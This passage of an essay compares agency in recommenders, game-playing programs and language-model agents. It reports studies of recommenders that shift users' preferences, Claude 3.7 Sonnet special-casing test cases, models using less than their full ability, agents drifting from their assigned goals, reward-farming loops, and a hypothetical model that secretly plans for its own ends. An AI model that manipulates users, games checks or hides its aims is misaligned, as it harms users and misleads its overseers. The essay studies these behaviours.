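| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but with items that users would not have valued under their initial preferences. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less. The recommender in the last row also received reward for the other two measures, which penalised it for changing users too much. Carroll and colleagues describe its engagement as slightly lower, but 5.28 is about 30 per cent below 7.49, and few companies would voluntarily accept that loss.

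They say they chose a setting where reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that not all real settings will be like this. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### What feeds do to people

The best recent field evidence comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

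For people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved them 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of policy attitudes and views on current political news (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If such attitudes follow a bell curve, that is like moving someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points. Neither party identification nor affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other) changed measurably.

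These figures compare people by the feed they were assigned. About 85 per cent said they had stayed on it most or all of the time, so the effect on those who did was probably somewhat larger.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promotes conservative posts, demotes posts by traditional media, and leads people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so it still affected what they saw, which helps explain the difference.

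Gauthier and colleagues describe another recent experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the algorithmic feed. This reordering did influence affective polarisation.

In earlier studies, during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Users engaged less and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The result on X weakens the inference that Meta's algorithms had no influence, because an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss earlier changes that persist. It doesn't show that they had any, since the platforms differ.

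Studies of YouTube's recommendations have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which users see more and more content of one kind. This finding is mainly about what the software recommends. The variety of those recommendations may not show whether they change users' views.

None of these political experiments compared a myopic feed with one trained on long-run engagement, so they can't test what Kasirzadeh and Evans or Carroll and colleagues found in simulation. The conservative shift on X could be a by-product of predicting clicks well. Kuaishou's live test did compare a long-horizon learner with a different method on real people, and the learner changed how often they opened the app, as its designers intended. But the reported results cover visits to the app and don't show whether anyone's interests changed.

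### Scoring two recommenders

The four characteristics that Chan and colleagues list separate the two types of recommender. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 3, the scores might be:

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-horizon planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click ranker | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Kuaishou's retention learner | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Engineers design the next-click ranker to put the most clickable posts first, so it only has to learn which posts those are. Kuaishou's engineers did not know which mix of videos would bring a particular person back sooner, so they left more of the method for the policy to learn, although they let it set only eight numbers.

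Recommender systems can get the top scores for directness of impact even though nothing happens until the user watches or clicks. The user is the person the system acts on, and having to respond doesn't make them a human in the loop who supervises it, just as having to swallow a pill doesn't make a patient the doctor's supervisor.

The two systems differ most in planning, but even the retention learner does not search through possible futures when a request arrives, as AlphaGo does before a move. Training has already made its choice of weights account for later visits, which is enough to count as planning under Chan and colleagues' definition.

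By Dung's rule, the retention learner has more agency than the next-click ranker because it scores at least as high on every characteristic and higher on two. The rule can't rank the retention learner against a coding agent with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 2. The comparison between the two recommenders supports the view that agency came in degrees before language-model agents existed.

The two-day example also shows how easily a difference in degree can look like a difference in kind. The planner switches from A to B as soon as γ passes 0.5, even though engineers can adjust γ smoothly. On a real platform, the threshold would differ across users and items, so the average behaviour would probably change more gradually.

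The planning score of zero may be too low for some myopic systems. Chan and colleagues, citing Krueger and colleagues, argue that even a simple predictor can gain agency if its training leads it to shift users' interests instead of predicting them better. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender does best in a month-long trial is also selecting among learners, and the trial can capture effects that each learner ignores. Krueger and colleagues did not test this kind of selection by people, so extending their result to it is only plausible.

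### The objection that it only ranks a list

A critic could say that a recommender only ranks items and has no aim regarding users, who decide for themselves what to watch. On this view, the company wants something from users, and the software is a sorting procedure it uses.

The reordering experiment on X weakens the first part of this objection, because changing the order of posts alone influenced how people felt about the other party. A ranking can therefore be an action that affects people. But this doesn't show that the ranking has an aim, since a chronological list presumably affects its readers too.

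Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison gives a way to tell whether a recommender aims to change people's preferences. The test is whether it would learn to make the same choices if its recommendations had no effect on later preferences. A next-click ranker would, so the critic is right that any effect it has on people's tastes plays no part in why it ranks as it does. Their simulated Q-learning recommender, by contrast, would not have learned to show right-wing posts to left-wing users if those posts had not changed them.

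Nobody in this literature has reported such a comparison for a deployed recommender, and it would be hard to do, because engineers can't stop a feed from influencing real people. They could train one policy in a simulator where users change and another where they don't. Carroll and colleagues took a step in this direction by training a network to infer changing preferences from users' choices. The network worked well on their simulated users, whose true preferences they could check.

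For Kuaishou, at least part of the answer doesn't depend on simulation. The system's reward is based on how soon a person returns, so it has an objective that concerns users, at least in the sense that AlphaGo has one that concerns the score. The gap between it and the older method widened over 100 days of training on live users, as one would expect if it adapts to the consequences of its choices. A critic can still deny that it aims to change what people like, since it might bring them back sooner just by finding videos that suit their existing tastes.

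One suggestion is to keep recommenders myopic so that such aims can't arise. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that this would also make recommenders less useful, because reinforcement learning helps with recommendation by letting the system observe how users respond over time. The same information lets the system learn how to influence them. They suggest a compromise in which the part of a system that represents the user's interests stays myopic, while parts that represent others, such as content creators, may plan ahead.

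### Language models inside recommenders

Since 2025, platforms have used language-model technology both to choose items and to redesign the software that chooses them. To rank items, for example, X uses a transformer that its engineers ported from Grok-1, a language model xAI had released openly, and adapted to recommendation. Porting the code copies the network's design but does not by itself transfer what Grok-1 had learned from text.

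*PLUM* (Mehta, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at YouTube and Google DeepMind took a pretrained language model, continued training it on data about videos and users, and then trained it to generate the identifiers of videos to recommend. They developed the system for launch to billions of users.

The identifiers have to carry some meaning for this to work. In an older design, each video has an arbitrary number, and the system learns little about a new video until people have watched it. A *semantic ID* is a short sequence of codes derived from the item's content. *HASTE* (2026) uses four codes, and the model produces them one after another, as it would produce words. The probability of recommending item i to a user with history x is

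P(i | x) = P(s₀ | x) · P(s₁ | x, s₀) · P(s₂ | x, s₀, s₁) · P(s₃ | x, s₀, s₁, s₂)

If the four factors are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the item's probability is their product, 0.08. The model can apply what it learned about familiar videos to a new one that shares codes with them. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the method, reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use semantic IDs in conventional ranking systems, where they help with new items.

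These changes affect how well a recommender predicts more than how far ahead it plans. A language model that generates the next item a user is likely to watch is still myopic, unless engineers also train it on later rewards. Its directness of impact is also unchanged, because it still fills a feed.

Language-model agents that modify recommenders are a larger change. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes agents at YouTube that read the production code, propose new network structures and write reward functions. The software then runs A/B tests of their proposals, showing two versions to different groups of users. Some of the successful changes have gone into production. Previously, people chose the quantity to maximise and a learning algorithm worked out how. Here an agent also helps define the quantity, which makes the whole system more underspecified, although people still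 decide what counts as success.

*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put an agent in a continuous loop on two large social platforms. The agent changes settings that govern how a live recommender retrieves, ranks and serves content, then measures the results and uses them in its next decisions. In A/B tests, it increased engagement on one platform without extra serving costs and saved resources on the other without reducing engagement.

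In Krueger and colleagues' terms, such an agent is an outer loop around the recommender. It could reveal an incentive that the recommender's myopic training had hidden, since it observes how users behave after each change and keeps the changes that work. Neither paper reports that this has happened. Engagement figures alone would not be enough to detect it, because they rise whether a feed matches people's interests better or has changed those interests.

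## Game-playing programs and language-model agents compared on goals

Game-playing programs are the clearest older examples of software with a goal, because the rules of a game such as Go determine who has won. Engineers who build a recommendation feed, by contrast, have to guess which measurable quantity represents what they want. Game-playing programs are therefore a good standard of comparison for language-model agents that receive their goal as a sentence.

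### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, to predict the player's move in about 30 million positions from human games. The engineers then improved a copy of this network through self-play and used the copy's games to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

AlphaZero needs only one network, which produces both the move probabilities and the estimate. To choose a move, it grows a tree of possible continuations. In each round it follows the tree downwards from the current position, and in every position s it takes the move a with the highest value of

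Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is how many times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves in that position, Q(s, a) is the average estimate of the positions that followed, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path with the result. After many rounds (800 per move in training), the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

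Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 100 tries, and c is 1:

| Move | Network's probability | Tries | Average estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.35 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The search tries C next. The network gave C a low probability, but the two tries so far led to good positions. If later tries go badly, C's average will fall and the search will return to A and B. Such a program can play moves its own policy network rates as unlikely. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's network put the chance of a human playing its famous 37th move at about one in 10,000.

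Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, AlphaZero's training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of tries that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The network thus learns to predict results and to imitate its own search, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

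In this design, the result z is the only reward, v estimates z, and the search scores finished games by the rules. None of these numbers depends on the margin of victory. When AlphaGo was well ahead, it often gave up points for a safer win, and an observer who thought it wanted the largest margin would have mispredicted those moves. Rajcic and Søgaard's tennis player could have wanted either to win or to win by a certain margin, but AlphaGo's training and moves both favour the first interpretation.

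### Habitual and goal-directed control

The demanding level of goal-directedness in Dung's account is what the philosopher Patrick Butlin calls goal-directed control, in which a system calculates what to do from the value of the possible outcomes. Butlin contrasts it with habitual control, in which a system has only learned which actions tend to pay off. Dung notes that habitual control corresponds to a form of model-free reinforcement learning, and goal-directed control to a form of model-based learning. A model-free learner can store the value of each action, estimated from past rewards. A model-based learner calculates the value when it needs it:

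Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γ·V(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, R(s′) is the reward there, and V(s′) is the value of what can follow. If the reward in some state drops to zero, the calculation reflects the change immediately, but the stored value stays wrong until new experience corrects it.

AlphaGo's policy network alone is a habitual controller, while its search uses the rules of Go to model what each move does. Suppose an engineer reversed the score of finished games inside AlphaZero's search, so that losses counted as wins. Near the end of a game, where the search reaches many finished positions, the program should immediately start playing to lose. In the opening, it would still rely on value estimates from its earlier training and would presumably keep building winning positions. AlphaZero is therefore only partly goal-directed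 in Butlin's sense.

Butlin argues that model-based learners act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals. Dung answers that this describes only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons also requires being able to reflect on those reasons.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A system trained with a correct reward can still learn an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward until then, just as the two explanations of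 the walker fitted equally well until the experimenter moved the marked cell.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe similar tests by the same researchers. Agents that had learned to open chests with keys in levels with many chests and few keys collected keys for their own sake when tested in levels with few chests. In a maze game, agents went to the upper right corner, where the cheese had been in training, instead of to the cheese. They did this even when the researchers had sometimes put the cheese elsewhere in training.

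A bad reward causes a different kind of failure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its trainers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the brick upside down. The robot did what its reward encouraged, whereas the CoinRun agent had a suitable reward and still learned something else.

The CoinRun agent was goal-directed. A measure such as MEG would give it a high score for reaching the end of the level and a low score for getting the coin. We therefore have to specify a goal before comparing how steadily two systems pursue it.

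### Where a language-model agent's goal is

A language-model agent usually gets its task from a prompt. The scaffold may store plans, notes and subgoals as text and feed them back to the model later. Training also leaves dispositions in the model's parameters, such as a tendency to be helpful or to keep answers short, which affect how it does any task.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their account on the stored text. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers filled with language-model agents in 2023. Each agent had a written description of its occupation, relationships and goals. The software recorded what the agent observed and used the model to identify important memories and write a plan for each day. An agent called Sam Moore, whose goal was to run in a local election, spent a day persuading the other residents to vote for him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue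 that the stored sentences work as beliefs and desires because the software makes the agent plan and act on them.

They conclude that language-model agents largely avoid both kinds of failure. Someone who wants the bricks stacked can write that the red one should go on top of the blue one. An agent told to open chests would collect only as many keys as it needed, because the model can infer that extra keys do not help.

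Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this prediction in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move through a grid to a goal square, and the prompt explained what keys and doors do. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In some of those runs, it may have crossed the key's square by chance. But in a grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67 per cent of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key.

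The agent did better in a test that the maze players would probably have failed. Its performance did not change significantly when Arghal and colleagues reflected or rotated the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. An agent that had learned to head for one corner would have done much worse. The researchers also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and could recover several planned moves and a rough map showing the positions of the agent and the goal. This suggests that the model represents the outcome it is moving towards, as goal-directed control requires.

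A stronger objection to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini is that the model reading the file may have goals of its own. They consider a future model that is asked to plan a Valentine's Day party and secretly writes a plan that serves its own ends. They think this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, its parameters do not change while it works, and any plan it left in memory would be readable. The first reason is out of date, since companies now train models to use tools in agent loops. They also assume that nobody would give the model biased prompts, but an agent that reads email receives text from people with their own aims. The written goal is still a good guide to what an agent will do, but it is not enough to be sure.

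### Sutton's objection and training with automatic checks

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, denies that language models have goals. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a goal has to concern the world outside the system, and that predicting the next token doesn't qualify because the prediction doesn't affect which token comes next. He also said that language models imitate people and, in normal use, get no signal of whether an action was right.

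Sutton's first point fairly describes pretraining. Dung does attribute the goal of accurate text prediction to language models, but only in Dennett's sense that doing so helps us predict their behavior. Inside an agent loop, however, the model's output changes the files it reads next. The lack of learning during use doesn't distinguish the model from AlphaGo either, because AlphaGo's parameters also stayed fixed while it played Lee Sedol.

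Sutton could answer that AlphaGo's parameters came from training on wins and losses, while a language model's came from imitation. This was more accurate before developers adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on a large scale. In a common version of this training, the model makes several attempts at one task, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward r_i of 1 or 0. The training program then calculates

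A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

and makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts pass, each of those gets about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

The result is a variant of the REINFORCE rule that YouTube used. Like AlphaGo's policy network, the language model imitates people before it learns from reward. The main difference is that the language model's policy also takes a task as input. AlphaGo's policy, π(a | s), depends only on the position, while the language model's policy, π(a | s, g), also depends on g, the task in the prompt. The reward depends on g too, so training over many tasks rewards the model for doing the task in the prompt, as far as the check can measure that.

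But a check can accept work that doesn't meet the goal. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the test cases instead of solving the general problem. Passing the tests and solving the problem can earn the same reward in training, just as reaching the end of a level and collecting the coin there can in a game.

When Patel raised this kind of training in the interview, Sutton treated mathematics as a special case, because working out what follows from assumptions is different from learning from experience how the world behaves. This limits the reply to tasks that a computer can check. But developers do train the model to reach a result on those tasks, so it no longer only imitates people.

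### Whether models use their full ability

Having a goal and being able to reach it are different things, and most tests mix them up. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by measuring how much of its ability a model uses for the goal it has been given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

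In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them any number of times, with a typical error of 10 per cent each time. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and a model that used its full ability would average 17 cm. If the actual towers average 16.5 cm, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring skill allows.

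To estimate each model's full ability, the researchers first gave it the parts of the task separately, such as finding the height of one block. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor tower.

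No model clearly reached full goal-directedness when it had to gather information, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. In an experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

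Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to write short outputs and finish quickly. A model that skips measurements could therefore be following a trained tendency that conflicts with the prompt. AlphaGo has no such conflict, because its engineers decide how long it searches and its training rewarded only winning. The experiments covered models from early 2025 and left out those that reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to current systems.

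### Keeping a goal over a long run

A model can also start on the right goal and move away from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this *goal drift* by having language-model agents manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent in its prompt either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used emails and news articles to push it towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch. The drift score was how far the share of its budget spent on suitable stocks fell below the share in a run without this pressure. If the agent spent 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score was 0.2.

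When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only", greatly reduced the drift. Pressure was most effective when the messages appealed to helpfulness or honesty, which developers train models to show, so trained dispositions again conflicted with the prompt.

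Agents found it harder to return to a goal after working on something else. In another test, the agents had instructions to make money first and then use it to reduce emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

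To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with one meaningless message of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. They suggest that agents tend to repeat the pattern of behaviour in their record, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. This repetition resembles habitual control, except that the habit comes from text in the current session instead of past rewards.

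The newest replication shows much less drift under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a forceful prompt, they found almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure, except in GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison. Switching goals partway through a run was still harder: the newer models recognised when to switch, but most did not stick to the current goal perfectly, and Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably after the switch.

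The newer models were then given the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continued from it for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Some of the others bought the right stocks with new money but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. These results come from a simulation with ten runs per setting. A smaller test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the size of the effect depends heavily on the environment.

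*Drift No More?* (2025) found that a model's drift from its goal levelled off over long conversations, and that reminding the model of the goal made the drift settle at a lower level.

AlphaGo cannot drift in this way, because its input contains only information about the game. In its fourth game against Lee, it misjudged the position after his 78th move and then played several poor moves. It failed to find a way to win, but nothing in those moves suggests that it was trying to do anything else.

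### Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, allows a more direct comparison because both reinforcement learners and language-model agents have played it. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures for battle and wins badges by defeating gym leaders.

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with about 2 million parameters to press one of seven buttons at a time. A reward for finishing the game would have come too rarely to learn from, so they rewarded smaller achievements. The network received 2 points for each story event or important battle, 0.005 for each new location, and further points for healing its creatures and raising their levels. The main version started the game after an early errand and beat the first gym leader, Brock, in 99 per cent of test runs. It reached the next city in 85 per cent and beat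 the gym leader there in 27 per cent.

The network's behaviour depended heavily on these rewards. Without points for new locations, it achieved none of the milestones. With ten times as many, it explored almost constantly and beat Brock in only 4 per cent of runs. When it started with Bulbasaur, a creature that can drain health from opponents, it learned to fight nearly endless battles against bats that drained the health back, collecting the healing reward each time it healed. It did this about 400 times per run and never reached the next city.

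The network also had a short planning horizon. When it could choose its first creature, it consistently took Charmander, which is a poor choice against Brock but takes one or two fewer button presses to reach. Pleines and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.997 per step, and beating Brock took more than 3,000 steps, so a reward that far ahead was discounted to about 0.01 per cent of its value.

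Small networks can get further with more engineering. *RL Algorithm and Policy*, a page from another Pokémon Red project, describes a network of about 5 million parameters that also reads details such as completed events from the game's memory. Its developers announced in 2025 that it had finished the whole game, with some simplifications. But *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes such training as brittle. The agents in that study only had to leave the house, reach the tall grass and win a first battle, and Mudireddy and Patibandla added several mechanisms to stop the agents from endlessly repeating actions or opening menus.

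Language-model agents get the goal in words. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) gave recent models screenshots of a Pokémon game and asked them to reach the first badge as fast as possible. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames (about 45 minutes of game time), GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames. Kimi K3, an open model, got no further than the early scene where a professor gives the player the Pokédex, an electronic guide to the creatures.

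These times can be roughly compared with those of the small network. The version that chose its own creature also played the early errand, and it beat Brock after 6,485 steps on average. At 24 frames per step, that is about 156,000 frames, almost the same as Opus 5 took. The starting points and counting methods may differ a little, and that version beat Brock in only 79 per cent of runs. It had also practised this part of the game repeatedly in training, while nobody had to write rewards for Opus 5 or retrain it for the task.

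In another test, Fujinuma and colleagues gave models the full list of button presses from Opus 5's run and 200 rounds to shorten it. Every model finished at about 395 per cent of the record time, almost exactly where it started. In the simpler game SuperTux, five of six models were about four to five times faster when they built a route from scratch than when they began with a slow one. Although the models' goal was speed, having an example led them to stay close to it, much as an agent in the investment fund stayed close to its earlier trades.

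Stored text can also give an agent the wrong goal. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro describes errors in the agent's written goals and summaries that took a long time to correct while it played Pokémon. The agent once spent hours looking for an item that exists only in remakes of the game. Unlike the reinforcement learner, which went wrong because of its rewards, Gemini was misled by a false sentence in its notes. A person could have found that sentence by reading the notes, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would predict.

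### Steadier goals and new goals

AlphaZero pursues its goal more steadily than any language-model agent in these experiments, but the difference is one of degree. The gap has narrowed, since the newer models in the trading simulation hardly drifted under pressure alone, although some still drifted when they had to switch goals partway through or inherited another agent's record. The small Pokémon networks pursued reward persistently, but often at the expense of progress in the game, so older systems as a group are not steadier at pursuing what their designers wanted.

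Language-model agents are much easier to redirect than game-playing programs. To make AlphaZero play for a different result, engineers would have to change its reward and retrain it, or alter its search and accept poor opening play. A language-model agent needs only a new prompt, although this does not always work. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the original prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before it acts usually switched.

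An agent that takes its goal from text can also be influenced by other text. AlphaZero can't be instructed or persuaded because it doesn't take text as input.

Language-model agents accept a goal as input. AlphaZero does not, but some other systems did before language-model agents. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind described value networks that take a goal as well as a state, written V(s, g), so that one network could estimate how to reach many different targets. Accepting a goal as input therefore does not by itself make language-model agents new in kind. Those earlier goals were usually target states in a single environment, whereas a prompt can ask for almost anything. Whether that wider range amounts to a difference in kind depends on how many of those requests the agent can carry out competently.

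## General competence and pretrained knowledge as grounds for a break

A language-model agent can repair a program and then compare insurance policies, although nobody built it for either job. AlphaGo couldn't even play chess. The main argument for a difference in kind starts from this range of competence:

1. Developers built or trained each earlier agent for one environment.
2. A pretrained language model brings knowledge of many environments.
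3. So a language-model agent can act competently in settings that nobody prepared it for.
4. This changes what people can predict about the agent and how they have to govern it.
5. So language-model agents differ in kind from earlier agents.

Reid and colleagues call language-model agents a departure from narrower systems, but they say so as background, without defending it, because their report is about what goes wrong when agents interact. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and describe language-model agents as a third paradigm, after symbolic agents, which followed hand-written rules, and reinforcement learners, which needed a lot of practice for each new task. They write that language-model agents can often do a task without any training for it, because they draw on what the model learned from internet text.

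### Language and memory

AI courses have taught the concept of an agent for decades, but the computer scientist Yu Su argued in *Language agents* that the new agents differ in their use of language. Earlier agents learned a fixed task, such as an Atari game, through repeated training, much as an animal does. Language-model agents use language to communicate and to think. If a user asks how their average weekly sleep has changed over six months, the agent can write a database query to fetch the records, write a program to calculate the averages, and then draw a chart. In the past, a programmer had to connect these steps. Su admitted that agents were still very unstable at such work, but considered it a significant advance that they could do it at all.

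Arunkumar and colleagues express the idea of thinking in language formally. At each step t, the agent has a memory M_t and a new observation O_t. It first produces a piece of reasoning Z_t and then an action A_t:

Z_t ~ P_θ(Z | M_t, O_t), then A_t ~ π_θ(A | Z_t, M_t)

Some older agents also worked out what to do between observing and acting. AlphaZero searches before it moves, and symbolic agents used logic to derive plans from stored statements. But a language model can reason about almost anything people write about, while AlphaZero can only search positions in its game and symbolic agents could only reason about facts that someone had encoded.

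Su also describes the agents' memory as "qualitatively different from earlier agents". A language-model agent's long-term memory is mainly the model's parameters, which hold what the model learned in pretraining. Its working memory is the text currently in the model's input, which the model can reason about all at once.

In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare this long-term memory with older knowledge-based systems such as MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. Engineers could permanently add a fact or a rule to such a system. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the fact in that conversation, but its parameters don't change, so it can't use the fact with the next user. The older memory was better in this respect, but experts had to supply every rule, which was slow, and the system failed on any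 question outside those rules. Pretraining removed most of that work. Bădică and colleagues call the change from explicit beliefs to pretrained knowledge a "fundamental difference" in how designers specify an agent's behaviour, although they regard "agentic AI" as largely a new name for an old field.

### How far Gato and AdA generalised

The claim that each earlier agent had one environment is false as stated. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe Gato, a DeepMind network with 1.2 billion parameters that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. They converted words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into tokens and trained one network to predict the words and actions. For the games and robot tasks, it learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist reinforcement learners. Gato scored above 50 on more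 than 450 of 604 control tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's performance.

Gato had trained on all of those tasks. Reed and colleagues also kept four tasks out of its training: swinging up a pole on a cart, an assembly task for a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in a 3D world, and Atari boxing. Ideally, Gato would have learned each one from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could take in only 1,024 tokens, too few for a useful demonstration. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a smaller version, training it further on examples of each task. Its earlier training helped with the first three tasks, but in boxing a network with no earlier training seemed to do better.

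Pretraining on text and images alone helped with collecting apples, where the scenes look fairly natural, but it didn't help with the pole and it hurt on the assembly task. So knowledge from text and pictures does not automatically improve action, at least in a network of that size.

In another test, Gato had learned to stack a red block on a blue one, and the researchers wanted it to stack blue on green. They spent 2 hours and 45 minutes collecting 500 demonstrations by hand, and added some simulated ones. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch on the new task. Earlier training helped, but a person could have made the same change after hearing one sentence. *RoboCat* (2023) reports a similar limit for a later robot-controlling network. The network never succeeded on an unfamiliar type of arm until its developers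 fine-tuned it, after which it succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

AdA, another DeepMind system, learned new tasks while its parameters stayed fixed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Some tasks had hidden rules. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube that came near each other might turn into a purple cube and a new black cube. AdA attempted the same task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds each. It kept its memory between attempts, although the world reset. It used early attempts to find out what the objects did, then applied what it had learned in later ones. On unfamiliar tasks, it improved about as quickly as trained human players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) had already reported broad ability on unfamiliar tasks in the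 first version of XLand.

So AdA had something very like the working memory that Su describes. It is also a counterexample to the contrast Arunkumar and colleagues draw between language-model agents and "stateless" reinforcement learners. But AdA could act only in XLand, where all its tasks used the same controls, first-person view and kinds of object. Even 10⁴⁰ tasks can cover a narrow range, just as Go is a narrow domain despite its vast number of possible games.

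It is more accurate to say that earlier agents generalised within families of tasks that developers had prepared in a fixed format. The argument can still use this premise, but the contrast is less sharp. Some later systems also fall between the two groups. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent that began as a pretrained model of language and images. Its developers then trained it further on robots, games and user interfaces, where it follows instructions in ordinary language. In simulated rooms it had not seen, it picked up the requested object 83 per cent of the time. It had pretrained knowledge, but its developers still prepared it for each type of environment.

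### Measuring generality

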